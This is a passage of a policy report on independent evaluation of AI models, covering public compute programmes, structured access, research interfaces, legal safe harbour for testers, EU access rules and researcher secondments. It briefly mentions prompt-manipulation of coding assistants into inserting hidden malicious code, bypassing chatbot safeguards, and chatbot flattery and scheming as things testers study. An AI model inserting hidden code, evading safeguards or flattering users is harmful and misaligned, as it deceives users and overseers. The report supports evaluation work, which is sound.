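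Those details may have changed. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists a different set of models, though the largest is again Llama 3.1. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and DeepSeek R1 dates from January 2025. Newer open-weight models are much closer to the frontier, so a researcher who relies on NDIF's listed models loses much of the advantage of studying open models. Adding a current model would probably help evaluation more than adding users, and it would require perhaps one or two more H200 machines.

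Anyone in the world can run NNsight on their own hardware. But NDIF's machines are for researchers and students with an American affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. NDIF counts more than 110 papers that used the service or its software.

### How much of the time goes to testing

No figure is readily available, for any of the three programmes, on the share of awarded time that goes to safety testing or evaluation. In 2025 almost 60 projects used around 100,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI's first phase, an average of about 1,700 each, and the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* lists AI safety research among the uses, along with chemistry, medical imaging and the arts, but doesn't give the number of hours that went to safety.

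NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* highlights five projects, two of which test AI systems. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette showed that an attacker could manipulate coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. A Cornell group built a simulated environment in which models untie knots, and found that the models did worse as the knots became more complex. The other three are a model that identifies farm pests, a model that helps plan cancer treatment, and NDIF. NSF chose these five out of more than 600 to impress readers, so they don't show what share of all the projects test AI systems.

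Britain's rules for applicants suggest that testing is a low priority. The priority areas of the 2026 open access call were AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. An evaluator could try to apply under the first. The Gateway suits evaluators better, since its examples include defences against attacks on AI and the detection of bias, but reviewers also ask how a project supports the government's industrial strategy. A study showing that a popular product is unsafe would benefit the public, but it would not obviously support that strategy.

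Reserving a share of public compute for independent evaluation would take little capacity. One per cent of Isambard-AI's theoretical yearly capacity is about 477,000 GPU-hours, enough for 47 full Gateway awards. The AI Security Institute already has priority access to public machines, so the government accepts that testing deserves some of the time, but it has not extended that priority to universities.

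### Who benefits

Public compute lets more people test models. The Louisiana team works at a university that is not among those that dominate AI research, and its result concerns software that companies everywhere use. If companies owned the machines, a team like this would depend on a sponsor with an interest in the result.

Shared public compute also trains students. NSF counts 6,000 in NAIRR's first two years, and NDIF runs workshops with a consortium of 63 universities and colleges. A graduate who has already run a trillion-parameter model can be useful to METR or a government institute much sooner than one who has not.

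Supporters also hope that public machines will let researchers repeat a study on each new model. The technical case for this is good, because a team that keeps a copy of a model's weights can test exactly the same model again years later. But the British allocation rules make repeated studies difficult, because an award lasts three months, each application must stand alone, and newcomers have priority when computing time is short. If half of the applicants succeeded in each round, the chance of winning four awards in a row would be about 6%. Favouring newcomers is a sensible way to spread access, but a long-running evaluation needs a small, guaranteed allocation every year.

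### Closed models, old chips and scarce engineers

The most serious limit of public compute as a remedy is that more of it would not give researchers the weights of Claude or GPT-6 to run on Isambard-AI. Open models are poor substitutes when researchers want to check whether a company's claims about its own product are true.

Public computers can remain useful for evaluation as they age. Britain dropped Dawn from the Gateway about 15 months after launching AIRR. Even a twentyfold expansion between 2025 and 2030 would leave the country further behind, because the world's AI computing capacity would grow almost 400-fold in five years at its recent rate. But an evaluator needs enough memory to hold the model and enough time to run it, rather than a fixed share of the world's chips. A machine that can hold today's open models will remain useful as long as the largest models stay near a trillion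 parameters.

Engineers may be harder to get than chips. Zenith took the University of Cambridge's computing team 18 months. Most researchers in the Georgetown survey said they would spend extra money on people first. A grant of GPU-hours alone does little for a medical school that has never split a model across four machines. At NDIF, one team of engineers does this work for everyone. Britain's 2026 pilot, the *Cloud access call*, offered about 20 small companies up to £400,000 each in cloud credits and provided software engineers to those that needed them. Universities were not eligible, though many of their researchers need the same help.

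### Who can turn the machine off

NAIRR's partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, so a team that wants to test OpenAI's models could end up relying on OpenAI's donations. Having a public body choose the recipients helps, because a donor who dislikes one paper can't cut off only its authors. But everyone involved will know that the donor can still decline to renew the whole donation.

Publicly owned machines avoid this, because a supplier can't take back chips that a government has bought, but their users depend on the government instead. DSIT will keep control of who may use the new British supercomputer. The open access call lets officials pause a project for high-priority work or urgent national needs, although they promise notice and help with rescheduling.

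The government also has a conflict of interest, because it invests in AI companies and decides how much computing time is left for people who might criticise them. Its £500 million Sovereign AI fund backs British start-ups, and the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* says that successful companies can get up to 1 million GPU-hours each. In three months, more than 200 start-ups asked for over 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply that if it did nothing else. There is no sign that officials have refused time to a critic, but a panel outside the ministry should control any share reserved for evaluation.

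### Machines or model credits

A funder could also give evaluators model credits, which pay for use of a company's model through the company's interface. Cloud credits instead pay for renting a machine, on which users must run their own model.

Model credits are the only one of these options that gives researchers access to the closed systems most people use. Researchers don't need engineers to run a cluster, and they can test a new model the day it goes on sale. A single £400,000 award from the British cloud pilot would pay for at least ten projects that cost as much as the Princeton-led team's $40,000 study of agents.

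Researchers who use company credits have all the limits of a customer's account, and the company sees every query they send. Credits also run out, whereas a shared public machine can run another study the following month.

Researchers studying the inside of an open model can buy a machine or rent one, and the cheaper option depends on how much they will use it. In 2024, an eight-GPU machine cost about $200,000 to buy or $650,000 to reserve for five years. At those prices, buying is cheaper if the machine is in use more than 31% of the time, though including electricity and staff would raise that figure. The best financial reason for sharing is that one professor's group may well leave a machine idle for most of the year, while a shared programme rarely will.

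Public bodies have begun to run models and let researchers send in questions. Jamison (2026) reports in *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community* that Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, launched such a service in May with models from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Even government testers may prefer not to run the models themselves. Hansen, a reporter for the technology outlet MeriTalk, writes that the American standards agency looked for companies to host newly released open-weight models for its evaluations. The agency wanted the models available quickly, and it did not want the hosts to keep the data, because the data would show them what the government was testing for.

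A public programme for evaluators should therefore fund both model credits and computing resources. Most tests of products on sale need model credits, which the programme should buy at the normal price so that evaluators don't depend on developers' goodwill. White-box studies need a hosted service like NDIF with current models on it. A smaller number of projects need supercomputer time, which is mainly what the British and European programmes now offer academics.

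## Structured access and legal protection for outside testers

Even with more public computers, outsiders can study the inside of a closed model only if the company gives them access. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named an arrangement for doing this without handing the model over. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, and other people reach it only through an interface that limits what they can do.

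### From controlling users to helping researchers

Shevlane was mainly trying to prevent misuse, since a developer can't withdraw a model after releasing its files. Holding back some of the files doesn't solve the problem. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT might be offensive, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online had full use of it.

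Structured access relies on two kinds of control. Use controls limit who may use a model and for what, much as a laboratory that prints DNA screens its orders. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from escaping those limits by altering or copying the model. In an early example, OpenAI let approved users send text to GPT-3 over the internet and could cut off anyone who broke the rules.

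An ordinary customer's account is already a shallow form of structured access. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane proposed giving researchers deeper access through special logins, copies of the model from earlier in its training, and remote analysis, in which researchers submit code and get back the results. The National Deep Inference Fabric now offers remote analysis of open-weight models, so the main obstacle for closed models is probably the owner's consent rather than engineering.

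One objection to structured access is that it gives AI companies a great deal of power over who may study them. Shevlane suggested that a neutral third party could decide who gets access, or that governments could regulate it. Four years later, the companies still make most of these decisions.

### What a research interface would add

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) identifies the least access that each kind of safety research needs, based on a review of published work and interviews with AI researchers. Many tests of what a model can do required only sending prompts and reading the answers, preferably after giving the model some extra training. Research into how a model reaches its answers often required access to read and change its internal activity. Some researchers had dropped projects because they couldn't get suitable access.

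Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API", an interface with functions that ordinary customers lack. For example, it would show the probability of each possible next word. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in every 1,000 attempts, a tester who can only count answers needs about 96,000 attempts to estimate that rate to within 20% of its true value, while one who can see the probabilities can read the rate from a single query.

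The interface would also offer families of related models. If a chatbot flatters its users, researchers could compare the versions from before and after its safety training to see whether the training caused the flattery. They can't explain the flattery by testing only the finished product. Researchers would also get stable versions, so they could repeat a test without the company replacing the model unannounced.

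None of this requires the weights to leave the company, but Charnock and colleagues note that a tester could use the word probabilities to work out parts of a model's design. A company could limit that risk by capping the number of queries.

### Secure rooms, enclaves and tests by company staff

White-box tests need tighter security. Testers can work under escort at the company's offices, using accounts that expire automatically, as outside inspectors do in other industries. Or they can connect to a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer designed to keep its contents private even from the computer's operators.

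In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. Its partners included Singapore's AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, which builds privacy software. They tested a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential questions inside a cryptographic "box". Anyone who tests a model through a normal interface reveals the questions to the company, but the box hid them from Google so that it couldn't use them to prepare later models.

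The pilot was modest. It tested Flash Lite, one of the smaller Gemini models, with a set of questions, which measures a model's answers rather than its internal activity. Charnock and colleagues warn that enclaves need every party online at once, and that such tools must become more efficient before they can handle very large computations.

A company can also run the tests itself and let outsiders check its work. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in areas such as biology and hacking. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results. OpenAI changed the final training process in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of their other suggestions. It asked outsiders to review the tests rather than run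 them because few outside organisations have the equipment and expertise for such large experiments.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) exam在ines Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of harm is acceptably low. Reviews like this one suit universities because they require expertise and documents but little compute. A reviewer can catch a badly designed experiment or a weak argument. But unless the company shares its raw records, the reviewer has to trust that its staff ran the experiment as described and reported every result.

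### What the companies offer now

OpenAI sorts its outside testing into evaluations by independent organisations, reviews of its methods, and sessions in which subject experts test a model. By default, testers get a model that is public or ready for release. OpenAI provides more access when it considers that the evaluation requires it, and has given some testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and full reasoning text. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and no payment depends on the results.

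The published reports that OpenAI gives as examples come from METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, a security company. University researchers usually get much less access. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program provides up to $1,000 of credits for models that are already public. At the prices estimated earlier, $1,000 would pay for six runs of the 50 physics problems or less than three eight-hour days of an agent's work. The Princeton-led study of agents cost 40 times that maximum. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, researchers who move to another university can't take their credits with them.

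OpenAI's much larger offer to 100,000 academics includes a year of access roughly equivalent to a $200-a-month subscription, or $2,400 in total. The median OpenAI researcher used that much in a day in October 2026. The offer is aimed at mathematics and science in general, and does not give people who study AI the weights or training data they have asked for (Axios, *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*, 2026).

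OpenAI is also running a Safety Fellowship from September 2026 to February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). Fellows receive a stipend, computing support and credits, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reports that they get no access to internal systems.

Anthropic similarly limits the access it offers through its research programmes. In 2025 its External Researcher Access Program offered free credits for safety research but excluded non-public and experimental models. Its four-month fellowship provides funding and mentoring, and Anthropic tells applicants that they will mainly use open models and public interfaces. These programmes help people start careers in safety research, but they don't give a university the access that METR has at Anthropic.

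Google publishes less about its outside testers. MIT's AI Agent Index records that the company mentions outside testers for its Gemini app without naming them. Readers therefore can't judge how independent those testers are. In August 2025, British lawmakers complained that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked substantive detail about external evaluations, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google replied that the British AI Security Institute and other third parties had tested its models.

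### One request from application to publication

Suppose a university team wants to know why a new closed model gives vague answers about drug overdoses. To tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safeguards are blocking the answers, the team needs a helpful-only version and the full reasoning text. The credit programmes offer neither, so the team would run a pilot on the public model and then ask to become one of the company's outside assessors. The table follows OpenAI's published terms, and other companies' terms may differ.

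| Stage | What the team does | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Applies for credits for the pilot | Refuse, or delay until the next quarterly review |
| Agreement | Asks for deeper access and signs a confidentiality agreement | Refuse, or offer less than the team needs |
| Access | Waits for the model | Delay, which leaves less time before release |
| Testing | Sends thousands of questions about overdoses | Suspend the account |
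| Draft | Submits the paper for review | Ask for cuts or corrections |
| Publication | Waits for written approval | Refuse or delay |

The pilot alone could start four months late, because a team that applies in early July waits for the September review and then another four to six weeks for its credits. At the rate METR measured, the length of task that the best models can handle doubles in less time than that.

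The company's power over publication is more serious. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, testers need its written approval before they publish their work. The outputs of any model version that isn't public on the planned publication date count as confidential. Ordinary results can therefore become easier to publish once the model is released, but a helpful-only version is normally never released. Results from that version would be the team's most informative, and OpenAI could keep them out of the paper most easily.

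In one of the excerpts, confidentiality ends after two years except for trade secrets, but the model may be obsolete by then. In another, the terms of the agreement are also confidential, so the team might need permission to tell readers what it had agreed to.

OpenAI reviews outside testers' publications to protect confidential information and check the facts. Both aims are reasonable, since a paper shouldn't include working instructions for defeating a model's safeguards, and the company's engineers may notice that the testers have misread a log. OpenAI has also approved several outside reports. But it could correct mistakes without a veto by sending comments by a deadline and publishing its own reply if the testers disagreed. As long as the testers need permission to publish, their work doesn't meet the definition of independent evaluation, and the public can't know how many papers never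 got permission.

### Universities or a few trusted evaluators

Companies have good reasons to work with a handful of specialists. Vetting takes staff time, and METR already has strict rules for keeping secrets. But a small group will test a narrow range of risks, and each member has a strong interest in being invited back.

Access may depend on connections as well as competence. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing somebody at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programmes. Their evidence came from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, so it can't show how common favouritism was.

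OpenAI also selects the members of its network of outside experts and decides who gets each job. Some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that universities, non-profits or NAIRR, the American public computing programme, should vet researchers instead. Each partner organisation would get its own access keys, admit its own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan had played a similar role in giving researchers access to Meta's social media data. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) likewise asked policymakers to create a programme with an independent mediator. Such arrangements would reduce favouritism towards individuals, although a company that chose its partner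 organisations might still leave out its critics.

### Security risks and how to limit them

Companies most often justify restricting access on security grounds. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) set out the risks in May for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research institute in London. The work drew on 39 experts, including people from frontier developers, and Google supported it.

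The framework covers seven risks. An intruder could steal the model, learn enough about its training to rebuild it, tamper with it, or bypass its safeguards. Somebody could expose secrets by accident, an attacker could steal a tester's password, or an account could stay open after the work ends. Any of these might lead to misuse, such as a cyberattack. Hurel and colleagues rate how much each type of access adds to each risk.

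| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading weights and internal activity | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing weights or safeguards | Medium | High | High | Medium |

These ratings are indicative, and they don't measure how much risk one more tester adds. Prompting has a "high" rating for the risk of getting round safeguards, but anyone with an account can already prompt the model, so admitting 20 professors would hardly change that risk. Letting them read the weights of a closed model could greatly increase the risk of theft.

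Few of the real incidents in the framework involve outside evaluators. The closest is Meta's release of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, after which the full model, including its weights, appeared on a public file-sharing network. Because Meta had sent out copies, the leak is a good argument against distributing weights but a weak one against letting researchers run experiments on the company's own machines.

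For most white-box tests, a reasonable compromise is to let researchers send code to the model and take away only the results they need. A probe for signs of test recognition might return a few thousand numbers from a model with a trillion weights. The company could check that nobody was extracting the weights in small pieces. Tests that change the model could use a temporary copy that the company deletes afterwards.

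Security measures can also weaken a test. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging testers' sessions and, for some risks, reviewing their queries, which may show the developer what the testers are looking for. OpenAI sometimes agrees not to retain testers' data, and Google's pilot hid the questions. A third party could also hold the logs and open them only after a suspected breach.

The proposed controls include staff screening, secure storage and a security assessment before testing starts. METR can spread the cost of these controls over many projects, but a university group planning one study can't. A national laboratory or public computing centre could make the cost more manageable by running a secure room for several universities.

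Hurel and colleagues found that access decisions remain ad hoc and called for common terms, shared security standards and regular revision of the framework as evidence accumulates. They did not try to define "sufficient" access. Their framework can help a willing company admit testers safely, but the company still decides whom to admit.

### Permission to test

Researchers who rely on an ordinary customer account need permission too. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service at leading companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, prohibited much of the research that finds flaws in models, such as attempts to bypass their safeguards. Enforcement was often lax, but they knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research.

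The artist Reid Southen, one of their co-authors, helped show that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning. In its terms, the company threatened users whose copyright infringement cost it money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and copyright law restricts bypassing digital locks. It is unclear how either law applies to a prompt that tricks a chatbot, so a researcher may choose a less sensitive topic to avoid the question.

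Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its disclosure rules. Those rules usually let the company keep a flaw confidential for up to 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would offer independent review of research proposals and a transparent way to appeal suspensions.

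A criminal could claim to be a researcher, but the legal promise depends on conduct. Someone who used a flaw to steal data would have broken the rules and lost the protection, whatever their job title. Suspensions are harder to handle because an automated system has to react before anyone knows the user's purpose, which is a good reason to have universities vet researchers in advance. A company also can't waive criminal law, so its promise may not protect researchers who test whether a model will produce illegal images.

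OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the exact scope remained unclear. Nearly a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. Researchers in OpenAI's programme for academics must still follow its usage policies, and the company tells those who lose their accounts to appeal through its help centre.

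HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). The standard is useful only where a developer adopts it. Adopters promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to exempt it from some of their terms, and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer but did not name it as an adopter.

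Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, expects researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. That limit makes sense for a break-in, where one successful entry is proof, but it fits evaluation badly. One harmful answer shows that a safeguard can fail, but measuring how often it fails takes hundreds of attempts.

### Duties to give access

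Europe has begun to require access for outside testers. Under the EU's Code of Practice, this access must be "appropriate", which could mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues match these readings to their three levels of access. Until regulators settle the meaning, companies could claim to comply whether they let testers only submit prompts and read the answers or give them access to the model's weights.

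For models already on the market, the Code includes promises close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards, and to publish the criteria for choosing them. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow responsible disclosure rules, and those rules may not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. A university could cite these promises to challenge a confidentiality clause. But the company still selects the evaluators, and the Code binds only its signatories. Meta refused to sign in 2025.

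Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model without the company's invitation, either when the company's documents don't settle whether it complies or to investigate a serious risk at EU level. It may demand access through an interface or deeper access, and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

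The Commission could therefore appoint an academic to examine a closed model without the company's consent. She would be working for a regulator, though, and might not be free to publish everything she found. The power gives universities no general right to check a company's claims themselves.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, comes closer to creating such a right. NTIA, a US government agency, observes in *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties* that the act treats researcher access as indispensable to holding platforms accountable. A researcher who wants a large platform's internal data to study risks to society applies to a national regulator, which vets the application. The platform can ask for changes only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must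 then propose another way to meet the request. The imagined university team would have no comparable outside body to turn to when seeking access from an AI company.

The law has worked slowly. Its duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, but researchers could not use the procedure for internal data until October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Researchers have also had trouble getting public data, which the act covers separately. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made getting this data too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which was obstructing researchers' access.

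A similar right for AI models would need short deadlines as well as a neutral body to vet researchers. Social media posts are still worth studying after a two-year dispute, but a team that waited that long for access to a frontier model would probably end up testing one that few people still used.

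## Secondments, joint appointments and keeping researchers in public work

Universities and public bodies can do little with better access to models unless they have people who understand frontier systems. They could borrow or share these people instead of competing with companies for them. A secondment is a fixed-term loan of an employee to another organisation, with a right to return. In a joint appointment, a person holds a university post and a company post at the same time. These arrangements are meant to bring what people learn from working with the newest models back to public work, but whether they do depends on where those people go and who pays them.

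Contracts vary, but the usual terms are roughly these.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who owns the work | Who decides on publication | Company shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor on leave at a company | The company | The company | The company | The professor may receive shares and keep them after returning |
| Company researcher who joins a government institute | The government | The government | The institute, within any secrecy owed to the old employer | The researcher sells them or stays out of work that affects them |
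| Professor on loan to a government institute | The university, with a full, partial or no refund | Depends on the loan agreement | The institute, during the loan | Much the same rules as for other officials |
| Joint appointment | Both employers | Each employer owns its part; shared projects need a contract | Each employer, for its part | The professor usually keeps them |

### Professors on leave at companies

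Several of the best-known professors who joined AI companies in 2026 have not resigned from their universities. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that the economists Chad Jones (Anthropic), Anton Korinek (Anthropic) and Alexander Imas (Google) and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman (OpenAI) are all on leave.

A professor on leave to work at a company counts as its employee for the purposes of independent evaluation. In July Jones joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI, and Anthropic said he serves on it as an independent expert. He may well give the task force honest advice, but while Anthropic employs him, he isn't independent on how its products affect jobs.

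Professors on leave may also be unable to publish what they find. Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers would not let them publish. He didn't name the firms, so nobody can check this. Anthropic's Jack Clark says the company's research improves the evidence available to everyone, including when the results reflect badly on AI. A professor can protect herself by getting a right to publish written into her contract while she can still turn the job down.

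Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says academics on leave ought to gain experience in industry and then return to teach what they learned to their students. But he expects most of his colleagues on leave to stay in industry. He doubts that the cycle will last, because it is very hard to give up a company's resources and go back to working with graduate students who have little equipment.

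Some academics who take leave to work in industry return to their universities, but others do not. Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026) records that Ben Levinstein, a tenured philosopher at the University of Illinois, took leave to join Anthropic and then decided to leave the university permanently. Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead Google Cloud's AI work, returned in 2018 and helped to found Stanford HAI.

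Nobody seems to have measured how many professors return from leave at AI companies. The closest figure comes from Akcigit and colleagues, who found that about 70% of researchers who moved to industry were still there five years later. Most were young and had no post to return to, so professors on leave may return more often. But the data end in 2021, and the companies' advantages in pay and computing have grown since then.

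Suppose five professors from one department take two years' leave. If 30% return, the department gets back one or two people with recent experience, and after holding the other three or four posts open for two years, it has to fill them. A university could make leave conditional on coming back. The US rules for lending out federal staff require employees to agree to serve the government afterwards for as long as they were away (eCFR, *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*). But an AI company could easily cover the cost of breaking such an agreement, so the condition would mainly influence people who were undecided.

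A professor who returns from industry can teach students how a company runs its evaluations, but her confidentiality agreement may prevent her from describing the models she tested. If she kept shares in the company, she isn't an independent evaluator of it until she sells them.

### Joint appointments

A joint appointment lets a professor work for a company without leaving the university. Sternlicht reports that before ChatGPT was released, leading laboratories, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, let established academics keep their university posts at least part-time so they could continue teaching and supervising students. Yann LeCun, for example, remained a professor at New York University while he directed Meta's AI research.

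The academics Sternlicht interviewed in 2025 disagreed about whether these arrangements had become rarer. Anasse Bari of New York University thought they had, because companies were offering millions of dollars for a full-time commitment. Others had noticed no change. Bari's view is plausible, but it remains an impression. The share of academic AI researchers with a second job was rising until 2021, but that figure includes jobs at hospitals and banks and stops before the period he was describing.

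Joint appointments can also compromise the independence of a professor's students. A doctoral student who finds a serious fault in Google's Gemini might have to report it to a supervisor whom Google pays for two days a week. The student needs a second supervisor with no ties to the company, and a written right to publish without its approval.

If a professor with a joint appointment develops a test on the company's computers, the company may own it, and the university could lose the right to run it when the appointment ends. Joint appointments are therefore better suited to general research, such as improving methods for detecting hidden behaviour in open-weight models, than to audits of the company's products.

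### From companies to public bodies

Someone who moves from a company to a government testing institute brings recent knowledge of how developers work. The US government tried this in April 2026, when it hired Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), a digest of Washington Post reporting.

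The Post's anonymous sources said that officials objected to Burns's time at Anthropic, which had been in a bitter dispute with the administration, and that nobody had briefed some senior White House figures on the choice. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns. Fall resigned three months later, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026).

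Burns had no right to return to his old job. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA), the main American law for lending staff to the federal government, covers state, local and tribal governments, universities, and "other eligible organizations", which are mainly non-profits, so a researcher at an AI company normally has to resign to take a federal post.

Resigning can be very expensive because companies pay partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's, only after a set time. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September over safety concerns, quit two months before any of his shares would have vested. He says in Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he no longer stands to gain if Anthropic's valuation rises. Few people will give up that much to be independent. Someone with $2 million in shares vesting equally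 over four years would lose $1.5 million by leaving after one year. That is about eight years' pay for an academic AI researcher at the 90th percentile in 2021.

Some company researchers are cheaper for a government to recruit than others. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Google and Meta had offered AI researchers large pay packages that vest quickly, sometimes letting them turn shares into cash within months. These researchers can sell their shares before joining a government institute. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could do the same with their vested shares once those companies go public. An institute that can't match company pay could at least time its offers to follow vesting dates.

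Britain's AI Security Institute has had more success with direct recruitment. Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI, became its chief technology officer. There seem to be no public figures on how many of the institute's staff are on loan from universities or companies, so it is hard to compare its approach with the American one.

No leading developer seems to run a scheme that lends its researchers to universities. Such a scheme could be useful even if the company kept paying them. A company engineer could spend a year teaching a university group to run a trillion-parameter open model across several machines, which few academics know how to do. The engineer should not help choose what the group tests or write up tests of the company's products.

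### Professors on loan to government

The United States has much more experience of lending professors to government. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), a loan can last up to two years, and the head of the borrowing agency can extend it by another two if both sides benefit, according to a guide from GSA, the agency that manages federal property and purchasing. The professor remains a university employee and stays on the university's payroll. The borrowing agency negotiates whether to refund all, some or none of the cost. Loans can be part-time or intermittent, according to OPM, the federal personnel office. After four continuous years on loan, a person must return to their regular employer for at least 12 months before another loan, according to the trade site AcqNotes.

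NSF, the American science funder, uses the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) to bring in academics, known as rotators, to help run its programmes. According to a summary from EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology offices, the US Government Accountability Office found that IPA rotators made up about 12% of NSF's workforce and 17% of its staff costs between 2008 and 2017. On average, a rotator therefore cost about 50% more than other staff. One reason is that rotators are exempt from the federal salary cap. The same exemption would help a testing institute borrow well-paid AI professors.

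Seconding professors part-time to a testing institute would be cheap. Two days a week from a professor who earns $186,000 would cost about $74,000 a year in salary. Twenty such professors would cost about $1.5 million, roughly the yearly pay gap between one top researcher in industry and one in academia. The professors could keep running their research groups, and they might see unreleased models that their universities can't get.

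There is some evidence that seconded researchers bring useful knowledge back to their home institutions. NSF (2022) lists this as one of the goals of its rotator programme. *Learning by Seconding*, a study of the rotators, notes that a university can gain knowledge and contacts through them without a formal alliance with the agency. *The value of insiders as mentors* (2020) found that within two years of a rotator's return, new assistant professors in the same department had substantially more research money and were more likely to win small and medium-sized grants than academics in three comparison groups. An earlier version, *The value of insiders* (Kolympiris and Hoenen, 2018), put the extra money at almost $200,000.

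The results suggest that returning rotators mentor their younger colleagues. But much of what they pass on is probably knowledge of how NSF judges proposals, which they can discuss fairly freely. A professor who had spent a year testing unreleased models could teach her colleagues how to design a good test, but not what she learned about a particular model. A department's success with grants may also come partly at the expense of other departments, whereas better testing skills would benefit anyone who relies on the test results.

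The right to return makes these loans less risky than resigning to join the government. A professor whom the White House dismissed after four days could go back to her university. But loans still depend on the agency being a good place to work. *'Handcuffed': NSF travel freeze threatens to drive out talent* (Harvey and Hiar, 2025) reported that in April 2025 NSF had a couple of hundred rotators, about a tenth of its staff, and that a travel freeze was threatening to drive some of them out.

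Outside money can also raise doubts about a borrowed expert's independence. Responding to criticism in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, said that both Biden and Trump used the IPA to hire AI experts and that he answered only to the president and senior White House staff. If a testing institute borrows a professor and doesn't reimburse the university, it should publish the names of any donors covering the salary, because a donor may own part of a company whose models the professor tests.

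### Past and future employers

Regulatory capture occurs when an official body comes to serve the firms it is supposed to oversee. A tester on loan could be lenient with a former employer out of loyalty, or with a prospective one in the hope of a job. The four usual safeguards are recusal, selling shares, a cooling-off period and a public register of interests.

Recusal keeps testers away from companies they have ties to. Burns could have left decisions about Anthropic to a deputy, which would have been a more proportionate response to his past than removing him. But recusal works better for junior staff than for a director, who has few colleagues able to overrule him. It is also hard for small teams, because if two of six testers came from OpenAI and two from Google, only four could work on each company's models.

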